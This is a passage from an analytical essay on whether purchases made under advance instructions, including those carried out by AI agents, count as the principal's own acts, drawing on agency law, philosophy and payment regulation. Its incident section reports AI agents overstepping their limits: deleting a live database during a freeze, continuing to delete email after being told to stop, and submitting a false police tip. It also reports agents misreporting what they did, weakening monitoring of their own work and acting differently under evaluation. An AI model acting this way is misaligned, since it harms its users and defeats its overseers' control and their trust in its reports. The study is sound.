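Regulators allow a few exceptions. In Great Britain, people can use a scheme called GAMSTOP to bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and they cannot lift the ban early. A gambler who regrets the ban loses some months of betting, whereas the nobleman would lose his estates for good. Holding someone to an earlier decision is easier to justify when the decision only withholds something from him and he will eventually get the choice back.

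### Toxins and threats

A person can lose money because she is free to change her mind later. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She does not have to drink it to be paid. If a reliable test shows that she has the intention at midnight, the money will be in her account by morning. The offer rules out outside incentives, such as a contract that would penalise her for not drinking. She can therefore see in advance that she will have no reason to drink the toxin once the money has arrived. Kavka concludes that she cannot form the intention, however much she wants the money.

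Suppose she could strap on a device tonight that would inject the toxin tomorrow and that nobody could remove or switch off. If the billionaire allowed it, she would have a reason to put it on, since most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But she would lose the best outcome in the original puzzle, which was the money without the illness. She also might not qualify for the prize. She would intend the toxin to enter her body, but she would not intend to drink it, because she would have nothing left to do.

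Kavka had already described a more serious version in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). A country may be able to prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, but after an attack, retaliation would kill many innocent people and achieve nothing. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He adds that a rational and good leader could not form this intention, and so might be right to try to corrupt himself. David Gauthier replied in 1984 that if the expected benefits of a policy of retaliation make it rational to adopt, it is also rational to carry it out when deterrence fails.

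An automatic system does not solve this problem, even though the leader would not need to intend any later decision to kill. A leader who only intends to retaliate can still refuse when the time comes, whereas one who switches on a machine that nobody can stop has already done her part in the killing and accepted the risk that a false alarm will set it off. If the court's reasoning about the Brineys' spring gun applies here, the launch is as much her act as if she had pressed the button that day, and deciding earlier does not excuse it. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but built one that left the final step to officers in a bunker.

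Britain also relies on people who can reconsider. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the four submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles. The commander is to open it only if an attack has destroyed the government and left nobody to give orders. The prime minister's choice is secret, but the options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, putting the submarine under an ally's command, and leaving the decision to the commander. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

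A private instruction like this would lapse just when it was needed, because under section 3.07 of the Restatement an agent's authority ends once he has notice that the principal has died. The prime minister's letter is different because the prime minister writes it as the holder of a public office, on behalf of a state that may outlast its government. Even so, the commander cannot ask what the writer meant, and may know things the writer could not have known, such as whether anyone at home is left to protect.

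The secrecy also weakens Kavka's paradox. An enemy has to worry that the letter might order retaliation, so a prime minister who thinks retaliation would be wrong can forbid it without reducing deterrence. A leader who programmed the order into a machine would have the same freedom only if nobody could inspect the program.

### When the later self cannot decide

A principal who has suffered a severe brain injury may be unable to confirm or withdraw an instruction. Under section 3.08 of the Restatement, her loss of capacity ends the agent's authority only when he has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found her to lack capacity. If the traveller were in a coma from which she might soon wake, this section would not stop her assistant from buying the ticket, though the rule on changed circumstances probably would.

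If authority always ended with capacity, people would lose their representatives just when they most needed them. Section 3.08 therefore lets a principal sign a document, usually called a durable power of attorney, that makes the agent's authority continue after the principal loses capacity or begin then. This is the closest that agency law comes to what the nobleman wanted. But the principal's earlier decision prevails here because she can no longer give instructions, not because anyone thinks she was wiser when she made it.

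The problem is harder when the later self cannot make considered decisions but still has feelings and desires. Ronald Dworkin's main example in *Life's Dominion* (1993) is Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her wrote that she seemed to read her mystery novels in no particular order, painted the same picture every day, and was one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if, before she became ill, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease. She might then catch pneumonia, for example, which antibiotics would probably cure.

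Dworkin would withhold the antibiotics. He distinguishes between experiential interests, in enjoying what one does, and critical interests, in leading the kind of life one thinks is good. Treatment would serve Margo's experiential interests. But she can no longer form an opinion about her life as a whole, so Dworkin thinks her earlier opinion should stand. He accepts that people who are still competent can overrule their earlier decisions.

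Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people do not live by any such view of their lives and take things as they come. People who sign these documents may also know little about what dementia is like, and by the time they find out, they can no longer revise them. In her view, doctors should not let contented patients die for the sake of values that no longer mean anything to those patients.

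Most people think we should respect the wishes of the dead, who cannot hold opinions either, and this supports Dworkin. But a dead person loses nothing when their will is carried out, whereas Margo would lose a life she enjoys if her directive were carried out. Dresser's point about ignorance is strongest when applied to someone who ticked a box on a form at forty, and weaker when applied to someone who nursed her own mother through dementia and then wrote down exactly what she wanted to avoid.

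Dworkin and Dresser would presumably agree about case C. The traveller is competent, so her decision to stay at home replaces her decision to go. Even Dworkin, the leading defender of following a person's earlier wishes, gives no reason to think that the ticket reflects what she wants now.

### A written request in The Hague

Dutch courts have had to apply an old instruction to someone who may have been resisting it. In 2016, a doctor carried out euthanasia on a 74-year-old woman with dementia (Associated Press, 2020). She had written that she wanted to die when she felt "the time was right" (DutchNews.nl, 2020), but by the time she entered a nursing home in The Hague, she was no longer competent to judge that. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee. When the woman sat up and seemed to pull away from the lethal infusion, her son-in-law pushed her back down.

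Prosecutors charged the doctor with murder. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2020) explain in *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* that this was the first prosecution of a doctor since the Dutch euthanasia law of 2002. The doctor was acquitted in September 2019. The Supreme Court's procurator general then asked the court to clarify the law, in a procedure that could not affect the doctor.

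The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) ruled that a doctor may carry out a written request for euthanasia from a patient whose advanced dementia has left her unable to express her will. The request must specifically cover that situation, and the patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The court also saw reason for the doctor to consult two independent physicians beforehand instead of one.

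Because the ruling requires suffering, it would not allow a doctor to end the life of someone as contented as Margo, even if she had asked for it in writing. A patient can give permission in advance, but her later condition determines whether a doctor may act on it. Although she can no longer revoke the request as a competent person could, the doctor may not go ahead if her words or behaviour show that her condition is not the one she described.

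A disciplinary tribunal had given the doctor a warning because it saw no room to interpret the woman's request. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that doctors may look beyond the wording to other circumstances that show what a patient intended. DutchNews.nl described the court as tearing up the reprimand, but the Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) states that a ruling of this kind has no legal consequences for the people involved.

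The judgment is most troubling on sedation. The court accepted that a patient might behave irrationally or unpredictably during the procedure, and that this could be a reason to give her medication first. But a sedated patient also cannot show that she wants to live. The court can reply that the doctor should have settled beforehand whether she did, and that drawing back from a needle may be only a reflex. In this case nobody could ask the woman whether she drew back by reflex or because she wanted to live. The judges wrote that the outcome in such cases "will never be self-evident".

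### Choosing beforehand and choosing on the spot

How much these disputes matter depends partly on how often earlier and later choices differ. Economists have compared the two in experiments. In some, a participant sees what another player has done and then responds. In others, she states beforehand what she would do in each possible situation, and the experimenter carries out whichever answer applies. Economists call this second design the strategy method, and the participant's answers are in effect a small set of conditional instructions.

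*The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) reviewed 29 comparisons between choices people made in advance and choices they made when the situation arose. Sixteen found no difference in behaviour, four found a difference, and nine had mixed results. When researchers let people revise their advance choices, few did. In an insurance experiment, two of 63 participants changed their choice after learning how much money they had to insure. In a trust game that charged a small fee for changing, 12 of 80 participants changed their choice, half becoming more generous and half less. Some participants may have stuck to their choices because they disliked changing their minds.

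Punishment was an exception, as these results from three of the studies show:

| What the participant could do | Chose beforehand | Chose on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Punish a player who sent a deceptive message and then acted unfavourably | 28% | 56% |
| Punish a player who acted unfavourably after an accurate message | 12% | 27% |
| Punish a selfish move when punishing was cheap | 0% | 42% |
| Reject an unequal division of money | 30% | 44% |

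In all five studies of punishment in the review, people punished more when they decided on the spot than when they decided in advance. If the timing made no difference, the chance of all five studies finding this would be one in 32. People seem either to underestimate how angry they will be or to decide against punishing when they are calm.

A much larger experiment casts some doubt on this. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) reports on more than 8,000 people who played two simple games online. They were about as likely to reject an unfair offer whether they chose beforehand or on the spot. Those who chose on the spot were more likely to reject fair offers and to reward players who had failed to cooperate, both of which look like mistakes. The games were neutrally worded, so they may not have made anyone very angry, but the results suggest that choosing beforehand can make people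 more careful.

In these experiments, an advance choice usually takes effect within the same session, and the only new information is what another player did or how a draw turned out. The experiments are good evidence about anger and carelessness, but they cannot show what happens to a plan over several weeks. This makes them less relevant to case C, where the traveller stopped wanting to go without losing her temper.

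### Programming a machine

Giving the instruction to a machine may also affect what people choose. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) describes experiments by Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch with 1,225 volunteers. In the main task, participants in simulated cars decided whether to run the air conditioning, which made them more comfortable but harmed the environment. People who programmed an autonomous car beforehand cooperated more than people who made the choices as they drove. De Melo and his colleagues think programming makes the immediate reward less prominent, so people give more thought to wider goals.

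Deciding in advance, more than the machine itself, may make people fairer. In *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented by Autonomous Agents*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) reported four studies in which people bargained more fairly through an agent than in person. But *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people were just as fair when they only had to state beforehand what they would do in each situation.

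In the same paper's game about saving for a common fund, eight of 12 groups saved enough when people played for themselves. Thirteen of 15 groups succeeded when members chose a ready-made agent at the start and could not intervene afterwards, as did seven of eight groups whose members configured their own agents. With so few groups, the difference could easily be due to chance. Most people who delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time, even though delegating seemed to have helped.

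People do not always behave better when they choose in advance. In the die-rolling experiment by Köbis and colleagues, even setting a rule for each roll made people less honest, which the researchers had not expected. Together, these studies show that the timing of a choice can affect what people choose. They do not show that the earlier choice better reflects what a person wants, since more cooperation or less punishment may benefit others without being what she prefers.

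### Patients who change their minds

Medical studies cover longer periods and more serious choices. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 articles that followed patients' wishes about treatment near the end of life, 24 of which had usable figures on stability. In 17 of those 24, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. The studies' methods varied too much for the researchers to calculate an overall rate.

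Wishes to refuse treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it. Hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients were more consistent than older people without serious illnesses. This partly supports Dresser's view, because people often sign advance directives while they are still well.

Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Murali and colleagues argue that earlier reviews found stability because those reviews relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

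Part of the disagreement comes from how the reviews count. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed her answer even once, and used the highest figure when a study gave several. If every patient had a 20% chance of changing her answer between one interview and the next, 20% would count as unstable in a study with two interviews and about 74% in a study with seven, even though the patients in both were equally steady. In the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional interview. Some of them may have later changed back.

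People's preferences also seem to be more stable about some things than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed a small group of frail older people for 24 weeks. Only 61% were consistent about how important it was to extend their lives, but at least 80% were consistent about each of five other goals, including being comfortable and remaining independent. Advance directives are often about whether to prolong life, the goal these people were least consistent about.

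These studies show that what people once said they wanted often differs from what they would say now, but they do not show which statement should count. They also offer little direct evidence about people in Margo's condition, because patients who can answer a researcher's questions can usually also tell their doctor they have changed their minds.

### Asking the same person three times

A better study would ask people for a standing instruction, ask them when the trigger occurred whether they still wanted it, and ask some weeks later which of the two answers they were glad or sorry to have given. At the trigger, researchers would let a random half of those who wanted to cancel do so and hold the rest to their instruction. If most of the people held to it were later grateful, that would be evidence for letting people bind themselves, but if most were still annoyed, it would favour letting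 them cancel.

The researchers would also have to record why people changed their minds. Gamblers who gave in to temptation might well endorse their earlier instructions afterwards, while travellers who had lost interest in Lisbon probably would not. People who had merely forgotten their instructions would be a separate group, and the researchers could test whether a reminder was enough for them.

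No such study could include Margo, because she can never again look back and judge between her two selves. Dworkin and Dresser's disagreement is mostly a moral one, about whether values a person can no longer understand should outweigh pleasures she can still feel. But researchers could test Dresser's claim that people sign directives in ignorance by comparing directives from people who have cared for a relative with dementia to directives from people who have never met anyone with it. If the two groups asked for much the same things, ignorance would be a weaker reason for setting their wishes aside.

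## Whether the agent's own judgement breaks the link to the principal

In case E, the traveller still wants to go to Lisbon, and the agent is trying to get her there. But she set a limit of €300, and the agent decided by itself to pay €310. If that decision was the agent's, it is doubtful whether the purchase still counts as her own act.

An agent always has to add some judgement. In case A it must choose between airlines and departure times, and perhaps decide whether to pay for a suitcase. Picking one flight out of forty takes more judgement than adding €10 to the price, as the agent does in case E, yet nobody thinks the purchase stops being the traveller's own act because the agent chose the flight. She had left the choice of flight open but had already settled the price, so only in case E did the agent replace her decision with its own. The amount of judgement therefore seems to matter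 less than whether it fills a gap or overrides something she had decided.

### Free acts and innocent helpers

Criminal lawyers face a similar problem when one person's act leads to harm only through another person's act. In English law, the second act normally breaks the chain of causation if it is free, deliberate and informed. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a drug dealer filled a syringe with heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the dealer had not caused the death, because the man had freely chosen to inject what he knew was heroin.

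Judges have since had to decide what a person must know for an act to be informed. Peter Farquhar died in 2015, probably from a prescribed sedative taken with whisky, and a jury convicted Benjamin Field, who had supplied the whisky, of murdering him. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial in *Benjamin Field And The King* (2026), holding that Field's secret wish for Farquhar to die did not make Farquhar's decision to drink whisky any less informed. The UK Supreme Court later unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*. By the same reasoning, a human assistant who pays €310 probably makes an informed choice if he knows what he is buying and the price, even if the traveller never told him why she set the limit.

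A person can be responsible for what someone else freely chooses to do. Someone who hires a killer is guilty of murder under the rules on accomplices. The law needs those rules because the killer's free choice would otherwise break the causal link between the hirer and the death. Agency law similarly uses authorisation to attribute contracts. When an assistant freely buys the ticket at €280, the purchase is the traveller's because she authorised it, whether or not she caused it. If he pays €310, she has not authorised the purchase, and because he acts freely, she has not caused it either.

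By contrast, a helper who does not understand what he is doing does not break the link to the principal. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need it and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges held that the mother was guilty of murder, just as if she had given the poison herself, although her plan had not involved the boy.

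If an AI agent is as innocent as that boy, its decision to pay €310 does not break the chain of causation either. But in *Michael* the judges could trace the death through the ignorant boy to the mother's intention, because she wanted the baby to die, whereas the traveller intended to pay less than €300. The unbroken chain makes the traveller a cause of the purchase, but that is not enough to establish that she bought the ticket.

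### Where software fits

The usual argument for treating an AI agent like the boy is that only someone who can be held responsible for a choice can make it freely in the sense the law requires. The law treats a heroin user's decision as his own because he is an adult in charge of his life. A program does not run a life of its own, and nobody can punish it. On this view, its decision to pay €310 is a step in a process that people started.

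On the other hand, an AI agent can read the limit, find a reason to exceed it and act on that reason. The boy could do nothing like that with the laudanum. If "deliberate" and "informed" describe how someone reaches a decision, an AI agent that knowingly pays €310 arguably meets both conditions. Freedom is harder to establish. The agent's dispositions come from its training, but a person's come partly from his upbringing, and courts do not normally treat an adult's choice as unfree for that reason. (The judges in *Quoine* could avoid the issue because the program before them was deterministic.)

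If the agent's choice were a free act, responsibility would shift to the agent. A practical objection is that software cannot bear that responsibility, but this does not prove that the choice was unfree.

Courts could also treat an AI agent's conduct like a storm or other natural event, which breaks the chain of causation only if it is extraordinary. The House of Lords applied a similar test in *Empress Car* (1998). A company kept diesel in a tank with an unlocked tap, a stranger opened the tap, and the fuel ran into a river. The company was guilty of causing the pollution because vandalism is an ordinary fact of life. In *Kennedy*, the Lords refused to extend this reasoning to crime in general because it would make people answer for other people's free choices. That objection is weaker when the intervening act is carried out by software.

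The event test seems the most useful of the three for allocating losses, because it depends on how often agents ignore their limits, which researchers can measure, and does not require anyone to decide whether software acts freely. Whether the purchase is the traveller's own act still depends on what she authorised or intended.

### Three ways to pay €310

The airline sees only a sale at €310, but the agent may have reached that price in different ways. It may have misread the instruction, for example by assuming that the €300 did not include a €10 card fee. It may have lost the limit during a long search, so that only "Buy a return ticket to Lisbon" remained. Or it may have understood the limit and decided to exceed it, as in case E. This is what four of the five positions imply if the agent is software:

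| Position | The agent misreads the limit | The agent loses the limit | The agent knowingly exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool view | Her act | Her act | Her act |
| Authority (on the repaired test) | Her act if the reading was reasonable | Not her act | Not her act, unless she treats her limits as approximate |
| Conditional intention | Not her act if she meant €300 in total | Not her act | Not her act, unless €300 was only a guess at a good price |
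| Liability | She pays the airline, and the provider reimburses her unless her wording was to blame | She pays the airline, and the provider reimburses her | She pays the airline, and the provider reimburses her unless she encouraged it |

Agency law and the philosophy of intention differ on honest misreadings. Under agency law, if a careful person could have thought that the traveller's €300 limit excluded fees, the agent had authority, and she has to accept the result of her ambiguous wording. Under the philosophy of intention, if she meant €300 in total, the purchase did not carry out her intention, however reasonable the mistake.

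The repaired test is harder to apply when the agent has lost the limit, because a reasonable person who had only the agent's shortened notes would also have paid €310. But the traveller did give the agent her limit, and a reasonable person does not throw away his instructions halfway through the job. It therefore seems fairer to judge the agent by everything she told it.

Suppose the agent loses its record of the limit but happens to buy at €280. The purchase is hers under the repaired test, because a reasonable person who remembered the limit would have bought too. A philosopher might call the causal route wayward, since the limit had no influence on what the agent did. But the agent was still trying to get her to Lisbon, so this is a much less obvious case of waywardness than the fault that made her software order tickets at random.

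A liability theorist would usually blame the provider if the agent's memory lost a limit, because the provider designed that memory. If the agent knowingly exceeds a limit, the traveller may share the blame if she gave it a vague goal and hoped the result would be good, as some people did in the experiments on delegated dishonesty.

The fifth position has no special rule for tickets. If an act needs a fresh human decision, each of the three failures leaves it without one. An instruction to ask first is a weak safeguard here, because an agent can misread, lose or ignore it like any other instruction.

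### Three incidents

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had told it always to show him proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025). The system was also under a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin later recovered the data.

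When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked and violated explicit instructions. This reply is weak evidence that the agent knowingly departed from its instructions, because a model can produce a plausible confession without reliable access to why it acted. The same agent had also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data.

Lemkin wrote that he understood Replit was "a tool, with flaws like every tool", but asked how anyone could use one that ignored all orders. Replit treated the deletion as its own failure. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced new safeguards. NDTV reported that he also promised a refund and an investigation. If the tool view extended beyond contracts, the deletion would instead be Lemkin's own act.

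In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an AI agent running on a computer in her home, to suggest emails to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to shorten its record of the conversation, and her instruction to wait was lost. The agent began deleting her email, and Yue blamed herself.

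Losing the instruction explains why the agent started deleting, but perhaps not why it continued after Yue sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop. It carried on until she ran to the computer. In agency law, a human agent's authority would have ended when he had notice of the first message. Dias Ferreira distinguishes between revoking an agent's mandate, which ends its right to act for the principal, and shutting it down, which ends its operation. Yue could revoke the mandate from her phone but had to reach the computer to shut the agent down. Goldman (2026) reports that she called the episode a "rookie mistake". She was responsible for trusting the agent with her real inbox, but that does not make the deletions her own acts, since she had forbidden them beforehand and again while they were happening.

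In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms. In the tip, the model claimed to remember someone who matched the description, although the page about the murder gave no description. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives.

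The tip arguably fell within the wording of the instructions, but hardly anyone would read a request for example tasks as permission to give the police false evidence. Adam similarly had no authority to sign the arbitration clause when he bought Paul's books. An agency lawyer would therefore deny that the tip was Anthropic's act, but a theorist of liability would still expect the company to answer for it.

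Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says Claude should not have submitted the tip. It also lists cases in which Claude exploited software flaws or worked around restrictions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations. The police still objected that the company had taken two months to detect and report the tip.

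In a separate assessment of more serious security incidents, Anthropic found that its models had taken harmful actions but were always trying to solve the exercises it had set them. An agent can therefore keep pursuing its goal while disregarding the limits on how to reach it, much as the agent in case E does.

### How often agents lose their instructions

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task is about to exceed that limit, the software usually replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, often written by the model itself. Yue's agent lost her instruction during this step, which engineers call compaction.

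In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated her situation with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025. They told an agent to suggest which emails to delete from an inbox, but not to delete any until instructed. After about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a summary replaced the conversation, and the agent received a scripted instruction to continue, which did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted no emails before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted email without permission afterwards.

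The results help to distinguish disobeying an instruction from losing it. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted email in two of those 25 sessions (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries omitted it (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction immediately after the summary, the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. A missing instruction cannot explain those 13, although some summaries may have misled the agent by describing the task as deleting emails.

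Wang and colleagues also placed 15 standing instructions in long conversations and found that summaries kept only 17% of them on average. GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. Length made a large difference. In one set of conversations, about 90% of instructions survived at 10,000 tokens, and the share fell as the conversations grew. A separate program that copied the instructions and attached them to the summary preserved more than 90% even in long conversations.

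Larger models from early 2026 had the same problem. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, although the software's instructions were to keep any constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. But the agents that cheated began before the first summary, so losing the rules did not cause them to start.

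Salle and colleagues also examined 44 coding sessions in which real users had given 269 instructions. Summaries dropped about 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The traveller's limit might be more likely to survive than the last two kinds, because the agent needs the figure to know when to buy. An instruction such as "Ask me if anything looks odd" seems more likely to be dropped, since the agent can finish the job without it.

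There is less evidence on how often agents knowingly disregard instructions in ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously weakened the monitoring or review of their work without permission in 1.9% of sessions in a public dataset and 0.0% of sessions at Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. These figures cover only one kind of misconduct and do not show whether the users had expressly forbidden it.

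Tests may also make agents look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. But telling it what the test was for improved its performance if the description was correct and worsened it if not.

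None of these studies tested an agent that waited weeks for a fare to fall. A simple program that checks one price a day may never need a summary, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. Still, given these results, a provider could hardly call the loss of an instruction during a long task extraordinary, so the loss would not break the chain under the event test. An ordinary traveller has less reason than the provider to know about compaction, which is a further argument for making the provider bear the cost.

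### Running the purchase again

Investigators can sometimes rerun a software agent's decision to pay €310, which they could not do with a human assistant. If the provider has kept the same model and a full record of everything the agent had to work with, they could repeat the decision many times. They could first check whether the limit was still in the record. If it was missing, they could restore it and see whether the agent stopped overspending. If it was there, they could ask the agent to state it. A wrong answer would suggest that the agent had misread the limit. If the agent stated the limit correctly and still paid €310 in most runs, it would probably have departed from the limit knowingly.

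The result would matter to everyone except a defender of the tool view, who attributes the purchase to the traveller whatever the result. But Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that an agent may behave differently if it infers what the investigators are testing, so they would also need to compare the reruns with records of similar purchases in ordinary use. Those records would show how often agents exceed their limits, and therefore what a provider or a traveller could have expected.

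Courts may have to decide as a matter of policy whether the agent's choice was free in the sense that mattered in *Kennedy*, because rerunning the purchase cannot show this. California has already settled part of this question by barring defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though the bar does not make the AI's act the defendant's own.

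## How payment law and agent software record advance instructions

An investigator would need a reliable record of the traveller's instructions to her agent to rerun the purchase. Banks have kept similar records for decades, because people let gyms, insurers and landlords take money from their accounts on later dates. The rules for these payments mostly settle who bears a loss, without deciding whose act the payment was.

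### American rules on bank transfers

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It has special rules for preauthorised transfers, which a customer approves in advance to recur at roughly regular intervals. The company collecting the money must get her authorisation in writing, with a signature or something equivalent, and give her a copy. If the amount will change, she must receive written notice at least ten days before the payment, though she can agree to be notified only of amounts outside a certain range. She can stop a payment by telling her bank, even by phone, at least three business days before it is due.

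These rules let an old instruction stand but give the customer regular chances to withdraw it, much as agency law lets a principal revoke an agent's authority. Notice of the coming purchase would probably have reminded the traveller in case C to cancel her order. But the rules on preauthorised transfers would not cover a single plane ticket, because it is not a recurring payment, and a cheap fare would rarely still be available after ten days' notice.

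Regulation E also covers people a customer has given access to her account. If a thief steals her card, she normally loses at most $50 if she reports it within two business days of learning of the theft. But if she gave someone the card herself, his payments do not count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that he may no longer make them. Under the official commentary, this applies even if he exceeds the authority she gave him. So if the traveller lends her assistant a debit card and he pays €310, she cannot recover the money from her bank.

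Regulation E makes the traveller bear this loss even though the assistant had no actual authority, presumably because she chose to lend the card and the bank could not have known about her limit. This rule assigns liability but does not imply that the purchase was her own act.

It is unclear how the rule applies to software. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so a program does not count as a person she gave access to. The bank could argue that she gave access to the company behind the program or, on the tool view, that she made the payment herself. She could reply that she never authorised anyone to pay more than €300. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections for such mistakes as "murky".

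Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, borrows more from agency law. It treats a payment as unauthorised if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Regulation E has the same condition about benefit, so under either rule a traveller who flies on the €310 ticket would struggle to get her money back. The result would be similar under agency law, because taking the flight would count as ratifying the purchase.

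### The European refund right

The EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015 gives people a right to a refund for some payments that they did authorise. Under article 76, a payer can reclaim a payment made by or through the payee, such as a card payment, if two conditions hold:

- Her authorisation did not specify the exact amount.
- The amount was more than she could reasonably have expected, given her previous spending, her contract with the bank and the circumstances.

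Suppose a guest leaves her card details with a hotel to pay for the minibar, and the hotel later charges her €400. She has eight weeks to ask her bank for a refund, and the bank may require her to show that both conditions hold. It then has ten business days to repay her or explain its refusal. For direct debits in euros, a payer can get the money back within the same eight weeks without giving a reason.

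Like UNCITRAL's optional rule on unexpected actions, article 76 depends on what the payer could reasonably have expected, but it does not require the other party to have known that the payer would be surprised. It is also narrower, because it considers only the size of the payment. The traveller expected to pay up to €300, so neither a strike nor her decision to drop the trip would entitle her to reclaim €280.

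For the €310 purchase, the bank has to decide what the traveller's instruction covered before it knows which rule applies. If she consented only to payments below €300, the payment was unauthorised, and the bank would normally have to refund it straight away. If she consented to whatever price her agent chose, she would have to seek a refund under article 76, and the bank might argue that she could have expected to pay the extra €10. A refund does not cancel the ticket contract, so the airline might still be able to claim the fare from her.

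European law usually requires the payer to authenticate an online payment in a way that links her approval to a particular amount and payee. This is close to requiring a fresh human decision, with exceptions that include payments a merchant initiates under an earlier authorisation.

The EU is replacing most of the directive with a regulation. The European Commission's 2023 proposal kept the test of reasonable expectation, and the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on the regulation in November 2025. The new rules have a transition period of well over a year, so article 76 still applies in December 2026.

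### A signed mandate for the Lisbon ticket

Legislators wrote these rules before software could make purchases. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents. Its developers have since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure logins. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example almost the same as the traveller's instruction: "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100".

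The protocol records instructions in mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy. An open mandate sets limits, and a closed mandate fixes one purchase. Both kinds come in pairs. A checkout mandate tells the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate tells the payment companies how it may pay. As AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the process, the Lisbon purchase would go like this:

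1. The traveller gives her instruction. The agent repeats back what it thinks she wants, and she confirms that it may buy in her absence.
2. The agent drafts two open mandates. A screen that runs on ordinary, predictable code, not a language model, shows them to her, and she approves them, for example with her fingerprint.
3. The signed mandates contain her limits, an expiry time and the agent's public key, which other parties can use to check that a later signature comes from the same agent.
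4. When the fare falls to €280, the agent chooses a flight, and the airline sends it a signed description of the order.
5. The agent signs two closed mandates for that order. They include a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the airline's description, so nobody can later substitute a different flight.
6. The company that holds her card details compares the closed payment mandate with the open one. If the purchase is within her limits, it issues a token that the agent can use to pay for it.
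7. The airline checks the order against the checkout mandates and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token is for this order.
8. The airline and the processor issue signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

The companies must make these checks with ordinary code, even if they use language models for other work. The agent may not reuse the open mandate unless it has received a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed, because it could otherwise buy the traveller two tickets.

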